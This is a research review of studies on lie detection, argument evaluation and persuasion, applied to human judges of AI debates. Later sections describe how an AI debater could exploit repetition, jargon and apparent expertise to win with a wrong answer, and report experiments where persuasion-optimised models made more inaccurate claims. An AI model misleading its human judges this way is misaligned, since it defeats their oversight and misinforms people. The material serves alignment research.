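Most attempts to improve judges have taught them cues. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies comparing trained people with untrained controls. Training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough for the average trained person to outscore about 63% of untrained people. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained people caught more lies (0.42) but were hardly better at recognising truths (0.06). When the training taught signs of honesty instead, only accuracy on truths improved.

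How much training helps depends considerably on what it covers. Programmes based on the content of what people say had larger effects. Teaching people to watch faces and bodies or listen to voices had only small effects, as did telling them after each verdict whether they had been right. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course in reading micro-expressions (fleeting facial movements that supposedly betray hidden emotion), a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course gained no advantage at judging videos.

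The lens model predicts this. Training can make judges more consistent and correct some of the weights they give to cues, but it cannot add information that is missing from a speaker's face. Verschuere and colleagues give the example of a programme on which the United States spent $900 million, which taught airport security staff to screen passengers for 92 cues.

### Relying on a single good cue

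Verschuere and colleagues took the opposite approach and told judges to ignore everything except the amount of detail. Someone describing a real event can draw on memory, whereas a liar has to invent details and may avoid them for fear that someone will check. Judges who consider many weak and conflicting cues may overlook this one.

In the first study, 39 students read statements about people's activities on a university campus. Some of the writers had really walked around the campus, while others had carried out a mock theft of an exam paper. Students who rated how truthful the statements were could not tell the two groups apart (d = 0.10). Students who rated only whether the details could be verified, and did not know that the study concerned lying, rated the true statements much higher (d = 0.89). Pooled results from two follow-up studies with 338 people were similar, with effects of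 1.05 for verifiability, 1.11 for amount of detail and 0.06 for unguided judgements. Classifying each statement by its average rating was 65–70% accurate for the guided judges and 50–52% accurate for the unguided ones.

In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people in person and rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10. They counted a score of 6 or more as the truth. This rule was right 79% of the time, correctly classifying 91% of truths and 67% of lies. The choice of cue mattered. In a separate experiment with videos, ratings of detail clearly separated truths from lies (d = 1.73), but ratings of how much people looked away hardly did (d = 0.21).

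These results complicate the lens model findings. The unguided judges read the same statements as the guided ones, so they had the evidence but failed to use it. The likely explanation is that detail is an unusually strong cue in alibis. In one set of transcripts, trained coders counted an average of 38 details in the true accounts and 26 in the false ones (d = 0.96), while the effect across all kinds of lies in DePaulo and colleagues' data is only about 0.30. Diluting a strong cue with others lowers a judge's accuracy much more than misusing a weak one.

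Verschuere and colleagues also claimed that judging detail alone works better than judging it together with three other content cues: emotion, unexpected complications and admitting to gaps in memory. In two experiments, the single cue gave 58.9% accuracy against 54.3%, and 66.4% against 59.1%. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. The results are less impressive:

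| Method | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Detail alone, with no fixed rule | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Detail alone, with a fixed rule | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Four cues | 54.3% and 59.1% | 64.2% |

Judges who relied on detail alone still did slightly better than those who used four cues if they followed a fixed rule for turning their rating into a verdict, but slightly worse if they didn't. The case for ignoring the other cues is therefore weak. All three groups in the replication judged content and scored above 60%, which is consistent with the case for attending to it. The replication had no unguided group, so its results don't show how much the guidance helped.

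Lob and colleagues tested whether relying on detail still works when judges can see the speaker. In their first study, with 109 people, judges who relied on detail were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for unguided judges. Watching videos rather than reading transcripts made no clear difference. The next two studies used videos with deliberately misleading eye contact, in which the truth tellers looked away most of the time and the liars met the interviewer's gaze.

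| | Misleading eye contact | Neutral eye contact |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, judging by detail | 59.5% | 83.5% |
| Second study, unguided | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Third study, judging by detail | 68.0% | 79.3% |
| Third study, unguided | 39.4% | not reported separately |

Misleading eye contact eliminated the benefit of the method in the second study and reduced accuracy in the third, where judges who used detail still did far better than unguided ones. The judges had followed the rule in well over 90% of cases, so eye contact may have influenced how detailed they thought each account was. But the original interviewers had also rated truths only 2 points more detailed than lies in the misleading set of videos, compared with 4 points in the neutral set, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect a weaker cue. Each set also contained only eight statements, so a few unusual speakers could have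 affected the results substantially.

Detail would probably be a poor guide for a judge of AI debates. It works on alibis because honest speakers can draw on a memory that liars lack. Two AI debaters who have read the same document have equal access to its details, and a fluent system can easily invent more. Verschuere and colleagues expect that liars with more at stake will add details to seem credible, and they suggest that other cues may suit other settings, such as fake news. Verifiability is more promising because someone can test the claim, but this advantage is lost if the judge rates claims by how checkable they sound and nobody checks them.

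### Getting better evidence

If weak evidence is the main limit, interviewers may do better by eliciting stronger evidence than by studying the existing evidence harder. One approach is to increase the speaker's mental effort by adding an extra task, asking unexpected questions or pressing for more information. Lying is supposed to be harder than telling the truth, so liars should struggle more visibly. But Verschuere and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found this approach was only 60% accurate, and only 55% after correcting for publication bias.

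Another approach, which Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues call the strategic use of evidence, is to ask for a suspect's account before revealing what the interviewer knows. Suppose a camera recorded a suspect's car outside a warehouse on the night of a burglary. If the interviewer mentions the footage at once, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks about the evening, someone who drove past innocently has little reason to hide it, but the burglar may claim to have been at home. The footage then contradicts the burglar's story, so the interviewer can recognise the lie even if nothing in the burglar's manner reveals it.

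Levine recommends questions that honest and dishonest people have to answer differently. For example, an interviewer can ask someone what their partner will say when questioned separately. An honest person can answer easily, while a cheater has to guess whether the partner will confess. Asking "Did you cheat?" is less revealing because almost everyone will say no.

Context can also reveal that an ordinary answer is a lie. Blair, Levine and Shaw argue that judges should compare what a person says with what they already know about the situation. If someone falsely claims to have spent Tuesday afternoon in a museum, their voice may sound honest, but a judge who knows that the museum is closed on Tuesdays will spot the lie.

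Some research supports Levine's view that people mostly discover everyday lies through evidence. Sanchez describes a meta-analysis of four studies in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. Only 17% of the indicators they reported were behavioural, while 82% were not. A later study did not find this pattern. People can also recall only the lies they caught, so these studies can't measure how many lies went undetected because nobody had facts to check them against.

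Hartwig and Bond (2014) note that strategic interviewing typically increases the differences between liars and truth tellers. They had too few samples to compare types of interview, so their 68% figure does not show what the best interviews can achieve.

An invented example shows why checking facts can be much more useful than forming an impression. Suppose a check contradicts 40% of lies and, because records are sometimes wrong, 5% of truths. The check would catch fewer lies than unaided judges, who catch 47%. But out of 50 lies and 50 truths, 20 lies and only two or three truths would fail the check, so a judge who called those statements lies would be right about 89% of the time, compared with about 55% for an unaided judge's accusations. Sensitivity (d′) would rise from about 0.2 to 1.4.

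Strategic use of evidence, diagnostic questions and contextual knowledge all let a judge check a speaker's claims against facts the speaker does not control, without relying on demeanour. A judge who goes by how detailed a statement is also attends to its content, but does not check that content against outside facts.

An AI debate could use the same principles, with each debater doing much of what the interviewer does. The rule that a debater loses if it switches answers already makes debaters commit to an answer early. A debater who knows the evidence could also get its opponent to commit to a specific claim before showing the passage that contradicts it, as lawyers do in cross-examination. The judge would then compare the claim with the passage, which does not require judging how sincere either debater seems.

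This works only to the extent that the judge can trust the evidence. Marking quotations as genuine, as Michael and colleagues did, stops debaters from inventing quotations. But the judge still needs the other debater to supply any missing context, and has to understand why that context changes the meaning.

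## Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

People usually examine other people's arguments more critically than their own. This is encouraging for AI debate, because the judge only has to assess arguments, not make them. How often critical reading leads to the right answer depends largely on the type of question. In logic and mathematics, people who read a correct argument often recognise it as correct, though many keep their wrong answer anyway. Exchanging arguments helps less on questions that call for judgement.

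### The argumentative theory

The best-known explanation for this asymmetry comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they define reasoning narrowly, as considering whether some statements are good reasons to accept another. Most everyday conclusions don't involve reasoning in this sense. Someone who sees people on a station platform, for example, just assumes they are waiting for a train. Reasoning is bad at correcting such snap conclusions, because people thinking alone mostly look for support for what they already believe. This counts against the traditional view that people evolved the ability to reason to correct them.

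Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could exchange arguments. Listeners who believed everyone would often be misled, and listeners who believed only people they trusted would miss a lot of useful information. Arguments offer a way out. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin simply tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he says that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. (She still has to take his word about the breakdown, so an argument reduces the need for trust without removing it.)

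The theory predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they make arguments. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons on the other side, and can save effort by starting with the first passable argument and improving it only if somebody objects. The theory also predicts that listeners will be more exacting, so that weak arguments don't mislead them, but will still accept strong arguments for conclusions they dislike.

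This theory makes a claim about evolution and a claim about how well people perform today, and only the claim about performance matters for AI debate. Mercier (2011), in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children*, concedes that evolutionary stories will always be speculative. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, suggest that reasoning may instead be a private version of conversation, which people use to think things through. They argue that if reasoning existed for persuasion, discussion ought to make people better at defending their views, not more willing to give them up. Mercier and Sperber answer that people would not listen to arguments unless they could tell good ones from bad. Both sides accept that groups are quite good at finding the truth by exchanging ideas, so the claim about performance could be right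 even if the evolutionary story is wrong.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

How well people make arguments is hard to compare with how well they judge them, because people usually judge different arguments from the ones they make. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to solve this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

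For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as a stranger's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. The answer attributed to them was the right one if they had answered wrongly, and a common wrong one if they had answered correctly.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer and then had to justify it. Having to justify an answer did little to correct mistakes. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, participants abandoned 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They were much more discerning when they thought that the same arguments came from someone else:

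| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument (those who had not noticed) | 56% | 58% |
| – when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| – when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

The sensitivity measure used for lie detection, d′, also works here. If rejecting an argument for a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting one for the right answer as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.65 in both experiments, compared with Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 for lie detection. The comparison is rough, because the people who judged the bad arguments had written them, but it suggests that judging an argument is easier than telling whether its author is lying. Judging arguments is still hard, since people rejected more than 40% of their own good ones.

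About half of the participants noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. They had answered correctly more often than the rest, so Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that the remaining participants weren't paying attention. Inattention alone would not explain why those participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

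People may also cling to any answer they believe is their own. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes an experiment in which people estimated life expectancy in various countries. The researchers then presented an arbitrary estimate as the participant's own and the participant's real estimate as someone else's advice. Participants gave more weight to the arbitrary estimate. This could explain much of the rejection in the logic experiments. Participants in those experiments who had given a wrong answer always saw the right one labelled as theirs, so some may have recognised that it was right without finding any fault in the argument against it.

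More recent evidence supports the asymmetry. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, participants recognised inconsistencies in other people's judgements more often than in their own. The reason is unclear. Participants spent longer on other people's judgements, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the difference, and making participants answerable for their judgements had no effect.

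Trouche and colleagues point out that people are also less critical of a stranger's argument if they agree with its conclusion. A judge in an AI debate who already leans towards one answer may therefore carefully examine only the case for the other answer.

### Groups and the Wason selection task

The experiments that Mercier and Sperber find most persuasive use a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "All cards with a vowel on one side have an even number on the other".

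| Card | Turn it over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E | Yes | An odd number on the back would break the rule |
| K | No | The rule says nothing about consonants |
| 4 | No | The rule allows any letter on the back of an even number |
| 7 | Yes | A vowel on the back would break the rule |

Most people choose E and 4, and only about 10% find the right answer alone. But in a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70–80% of participants solved the puzzle when they discussed it in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) calls this a dramatic demonstration of what discussion can do.

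A much larger set of discussions shows a smaller effect. For *DeliData* (2021), researchers collected 500 online conversations in which groups of two to five people discussed the puzzle by text chat. About 11% of participants solved it alone and 33% after the discussion, so the success rate tripled but most people still got it wrong. According to *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), 64% of the groups improved. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), which reuses the same conversations, notes that they all concern the abstract version of the rule, and that people reason differently when the rule is about a familiar social situation. Text chat between strangers is closer to an AI debate than face-to-face conversation is, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide.

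Mercier and Sperber argue that groups don't simply follow their cleverest member, because transcripts show most people changing their minds only once they are thoroughly convinced that they were wrong. It would also be hard to know whom to follow, since general intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on the puzzle.

*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* poses another challenge. It replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned as much from them as from ordinary group work, so discussion is not the only way to improve on the puzzle. The researchers credited the pooling of information and feedback from payoffs. Mercier holds that people must share some incentive for a discussion to work, even if it is only a wish to hold accurate beliefs, which raises a worry about AI debate because the debaters have opposite goals. The auctions show that people can learn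 despite competing interests, but the bidders learned from their payoffs, and the judge of a debate gets no such feedback.

### What a single correct argument can do

In a group, people can ask questions and answer objections. The judge of a written debate may only be able to read, so experiments in which people read a single argument are more relevant.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier first used puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. After answering, 42 students in Paris read an argument from an earlier participant, printed without any expressions of confidence.

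The other experiments used a puzzle about marriage. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married.

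| Puzzle and what people read | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball type, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 cases | 0 of 35 cases |
| Marriage, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 people | 0 of 19 people |
| Marriage, one opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 people | 0 of 20 people |
| Marriage, arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 people | 0 of 5 people |

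Confidence made little difference to whether people changed a wrong answer. In the largest experiment, 42% of the more confident half did so, compared with 36% of the less confident half. The wording of the correct argument was not enough to persuade most people. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer correct, it persuaded only 1 person in 26. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment in which people assessed equally strong arguments similarly whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted.

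The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence about debate judges than they seem. In the marriage experiments, the researchers counted people as right only if they could explain why their answer was correct, so these people already understood the puzzle. A debate judge usually doesn't have that understanding.

The final row comes closest to a debate, because everyone read an argument for each answer. Only 5 of the 55 people were right beforehand, and 26 (47%) were right afterwards, even though one of the arguments was a short, valid proof. In an AI debate between two answers, that result would be slightly worse than chance. But the researchers had picked a puzzle that misleads most people, and neither argument addressed the other, whereas a debater could have pointed out that Linda's status makes no difference.

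Discussion was more effective. When students in Switzerland discussed the marriage puzzle in groups, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of the 22 groups began with at least one member who understood the puzzle, and all eleven reached the right answer. In five of these, one person convinced all the others, who had agreed on the same wrong answer. Another three groups solved it although nobody had been right at the start. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two similar puzzles on their own, including one designed to identify students who had only learned to answer yes.

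Other experiments have found that a confident person with the wrong answer can prevail over a less confident person with the right one. Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. One possible reason is that people sometimes guess the right option and so have no argument to offer for it.

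### Demonstrability

Whether the truth prevails in a discussion depends on demonstrability, the degree to which people can recognise a correct answer once someone explains it. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
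3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When all four conditions hold, psychologists often find that "truth wins", meaning that one member who understands the problem is enough to convince the rest of the group. The marriage puzzle easily meets these conditions. Everyone accepts the same logic, the puzzle contains all the information needed, and the proof takes one sentence.

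The fourth condition requires more than knowing the answer. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment by Claidière and colleagues in which some participants accepted the right answer to a puzzle only because the experimenters told them it was correct. When they had to convince someone else, none of them gave that reason, and they made up bad arguments instead.

A capable AI debater should be able to meet the fourth condition, although a word limit may leave it too little room. The others are harder to meet in AI debates. When a debate is designed so that the judge has less information than the debaters, the judge depends on what they quote. On a technical question, the judge may not know enough to recognise a proof. On questions of policy or ethics, people may not agree on what would settle the matter.

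Discussion helps less when answers are hard to demonstrate. Mercier compares groups with individuals in several studies. On logical and mathematical problems, discussion could nearly triple the success rate. In studies of lie detection, forecasting, biology problems, medical diagnosis and judicial decisions, it improved performance by at most about 30%. Part of the difference is that a success rate that starts at 54% cannot triple. But arguments are also less effective on these tasks. When people estimate a quantity, for example, they can't easily prove each other wrong, so they tend to give more weight to whoever seems more confident.

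Even when everyone reasons well, the available evidence may favour the wrong answer. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early 20th century, and Mercier and Sperber attribute this mistake to the state of knowledge at the time rather than to poor reasoning.

Some problems fall between those with provable answers and those that depend on judgement. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked people to work out a hidden rule from examples. A single counterexample can refute a proposed rule, but no number of matching examples can prove it. Groups of four were as good as the best of four separate individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct one. This suggests that judges may do better when a debater can show that a claim is false than when a debater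 has to show that one is true.

### The Bayesian account of fallacies

Most arguments outside logic and mathematics can support a conclusion but not prove it, so a judge needs to know how much support they provide. Textbooks treat some common arguments as fallacies, such as "Nobody has shown that this drug is harmful, so it is safe." In *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue that such arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content, and that their strength can be measured using probability theory.

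Their account uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a judge thinks a drug is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, so the odds are 1 to 1. A trial then finds no harm, as it would 95% of the time if the drug were harmless. How much this result should change the judge's odds depends on how often a trial would miss the harm if the drug were harmful.

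| Trial | Chance of missing real harm | Strength of the evidence | Probability that the drug is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 54% |
| Large | 5% | 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 | 95% |

The argument is worded the same way in both cases, but the small trial should barely change the judge's mind, while the large one should nearly settle the matter. The right conclusion also depends on what the judge believed beforehand, so a judge who had given the drug only a 10% chance of being harmless should end at 68% after the large trial.

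Judges of debates are likely to reason, "The other debater did not refute this claim, so it is probably true." The strength of this argument depends on how likely the opponent was to find a flaw and expose it within the word limit. If the opponent is weak, its silence is weak evidence for the claim, just as a small trial that finds no problem is weak evidence that none exists.

People seem to follow these principles to some extent. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments on arguments usually called fallacies, in which people rejected the unsound ones and accepted the others in proportion to their support. A slippery-slope argument, for instance, is reasonable to the degree that the first step makes the later ones likely. People also discount appeals to authority when the authority is not an expert or has a conflict of interest. They are less impartial about politics. PsyPost's *people struggle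 to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports that agreement with a conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did.

Everyday examples are relatively easy to judge because people have some idea of the probabilities. A layperson judging a technical debate may have no idea how often a small trial misses real harm, and may have to rely on the debaters to tell them.

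### How skilled are untrained people?

In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments* (2011), the philosopher Maralee Harrell disputes that people without training judge arguments well. Harrell distinguishes evaluating an argument's content, which means deciding whether its premises are true, from evaluating its structure, which means deciding whether the premises would support the conclusion if they were true. Harrell's own studies found that untrained college students could identify an argument's conclusion, but without prompting they were poor at identifying its premises and how those premises supported the conclusion.

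Harrell also argues that several studies cited by Mercier and Sperber actually count against them. They reply to each:

| Harrell's reading | Mercier and Sperber's reply |
|---|---|
| People place the burden of proof differently depending on who speaks first | The opening statements were contentious, so it was reasonable to expect more of the first speaker |
| People mistake harmless repetition for circular reasoning | The repetition was not harmless, and people were right to mark the arguments down |
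| People reason less well when they take part in an argument than when they watch one | In one study they were being polite and still spotted the fallacies in a rougher discussion; in another, the question was about their opinions, not about logic |

These replies are plausible, though the first leaves open whether the order of speeches could also sway the judge of a debate. The last dispute matters less for AI debate because the judge watches the argument, which is the easier position if Harrell is right.

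Other critics object that researchers who study persuasion select their "strong" and "weak" arguments by testing which ones people find convincing, so naturally people find the strong ones more convincing. Mercier and Sperber answer that the strong arguments do give better support. In one study, a strong argument for a new university exam was that graduates of universities with such exams earn higher starting salaries, while a weak one appealed to a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks.

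Their general reply to Harrell is that most of the studies showing poor performance tested knowledge *about* arguments, such as the ability to label an argument's parts or diagram it. They compare this with grammar, since people can speak a language fluently without knowing what a verb is. They accept that training improves skills, but maintain that even untrained people reason much better in a discussion than on abstract problems.

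This is a better defense of their theory than a reassurance to anyone choosing judges for AI debates, because one of the skills they set aside as more advanced is understanding long written arguments, which many debates will require. A judge who cannot work out which premises a conclusion depends on may see that a debater has refuted a premise without knowing whether the conclusion still holds.

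## When are people persuaded by something other than the quality of an argument?

People who cannot follow an argument, or don't care enough to try, still form an opinion about it. They may accept a conclusion because an expert holds it, because it seems to have many reasons behind it, or because they have heard it before. An AI debater could exploit most of these tendencies to defend a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

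### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of when people weigh arguments and when they take shortcuts is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message, for instance by comparing it with what one already knows or looking for objections. When people have both the motivation and the ability to do this, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. If they lack either one, they take the peripheral route and rely on peripheral cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the length of the message, which can make a conclusion seem acceptable even if they haven't thought about the reasons for it.

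It can be hard to tell whether someone was persuaded by the quality of an argument. Chaiken (1980) varied how many arguments people received and how likeable the speaker was. People with a personal stake in the issue changed their opinions more after hearing more arguments, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. For people without a stake, only likeability mattered. The people with a stake may have weighed the arguments, or they may only have responded to how many there were. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) point out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that a listener can notice that a speaker has six reasons rather than two without thinking about any of them.

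They therefore kept the number of arguments constant and varied their quality. In their experiment, 145 students at the University of Missouri listened to a recorded speech in favour of making students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers said that they wanted ratings of the recording's broadcast quality, and varied three things:

- **Personal stake.** Half of the students learned that the exam might begin the following year. The others learned that it might begin in ten years, long after they had left.
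- **Expertise.** The speech supposedly came either from a class at a local high school or from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.
- **Argument quality.** The strong version relied on data, such as evidence that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes. One of its arguments was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions had eight arguments and were equally long.

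The table shows how favourable each group was to the exam afterwards, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam next year** | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| **Exam in ten years** | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students whom the exam might affect, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 standard deviations and an expert source by only 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised it by 0.3 and an expert source by 0.7. Each group had only about 18 students, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the differences between the groups in both effects were statistically significant.

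Strong arguments also made the speaker seem better qualified, raising ratings of the speaker's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale. The expert source raised them only from 5.7 to 6.8. People therefore infer competence partly from what a speaker says, which makes it slightly less worrying that apparent competence, as noted earlier, is the cue that most affects whom they believe.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern using magazine advertisements, with sports celebrities in place of the expert commission. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction.

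Developers can motivate the judges of AI debates by paying them for correct verdicts, but payment doesn't give judges the ability to weigh the arguments. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a judge who cannot follow a dispute about quantum computing will rely on peripheral cues, even if they want to get the answer right.

### What makes an argument "strong"?

The main criticism of this research, which Mercier and Sperber also had to answer, is about how psychologists choose the arguments. Petty and colleagues took their strong arguments from a pool that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak ones from a pool that had prompted mostly counterarguments. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) that the prediction can then hardly fail.

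The experiment still shows that a personal stake makes people pay more attention to content, but not that attentive people prefer sound arguments to unsound ones, which AI debate requires. A fallacy that most people find convincing would count as a strong argument in such a pretest. Mercier and Sperber reply that the strong arguments really did give better support. This is plausible when the strong argument cites test scores and the weak one cites a friend's career, but the pretest might not sort subtler arguments correctly.

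*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* divides argument quality into strength and valence. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken explain that valence is how desirable a policy's effects would be, and strength is how probable those effects are. When they varied the two separately, texts that promised more desirable effects were more persuasive. Desirability is a good reason to support a policy, but it has no bearing on whether a factual claim is true. A judge who favors an argument because its conclusion is appealing may have thought about it carefully and still be no closer to the right answer.

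Other critics say the model is so flexible that it is hard to refute, because the same feature can serve as a cue, an argument or a source of bias, depending on how much someone is thinking. A rival theory, the unimodel, treats the two routes as a single process that handles both easy and difficult information. Which theory is right matters little for AI debate, because both allow that people may rely on simple information when the arguments are too hard for them.

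### Repetition and irrelevant detail

Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated it in 1977 by having students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Only the repeated statements gained credibility. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. When Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies in 2010, they found an effect of between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

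The effect of repetition fades with time. In a 2021 study by Emma Henderson and colleagues, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale when people saw the statements again within minutes, and by 0.14 points after a month. A debate usually lasts minutes or hours, so judges would hear repeated claims while the effect is strongest.

Knowledge only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe statements that contradicted facts they knew, such as "A sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots." In 2020 Nadia Brashier and colleagues had people judge each statement's accuracy when they first read it. This eliminated the effect for falsehoods that people knew enough to reject, but not for claims they knew nothing about. The judge of a debate is also looking for errors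 from the start, but often has no relevant knowledge. An honest debater who quotes a false claim to rebut it also repeats it, which could make the judge more inclined to believe it.

Irrelevant technical detail can make a bad explanation more appealing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good explanations of psychological findings and bad ones that merely restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning. People without training in neuroscience and students taking a course in it found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, but experts did not.

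Later studies replicated the effect with text but mostly not with pictures. In 2013 Robert Michael, Eryn Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found that adding a brain image to an article made it little or no more convincing. A 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a small overall effect. The effect was larger on how satisfying people found an explanation than on how convincing they found it or on mock jurors' verdicts. An AI debater could easily fill its arguments with jargon, but a judge who finds them more satisfying will not necessarily rule in its favour.

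Even an empty reason can persuade people when little is at stake. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed without a reason and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When the person had many copies to make, the empty reason made no difference. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since people with more to lose had more reason to think about the request.

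### What makes AI systems persuasive

AI systems could in principle use any of these techniques, but in recent experiments they have persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

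The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

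One of the methods resembles the way developers would train a debater. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among open-source models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody was there to point out the errors, so the model wasn't penalized for them. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to expose inaccurate claims so that they hurt the debater who makes them.

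The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more, not the reason these models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A debater may therefore gain little from lying itself, but listeners did not penalise the false claims either.

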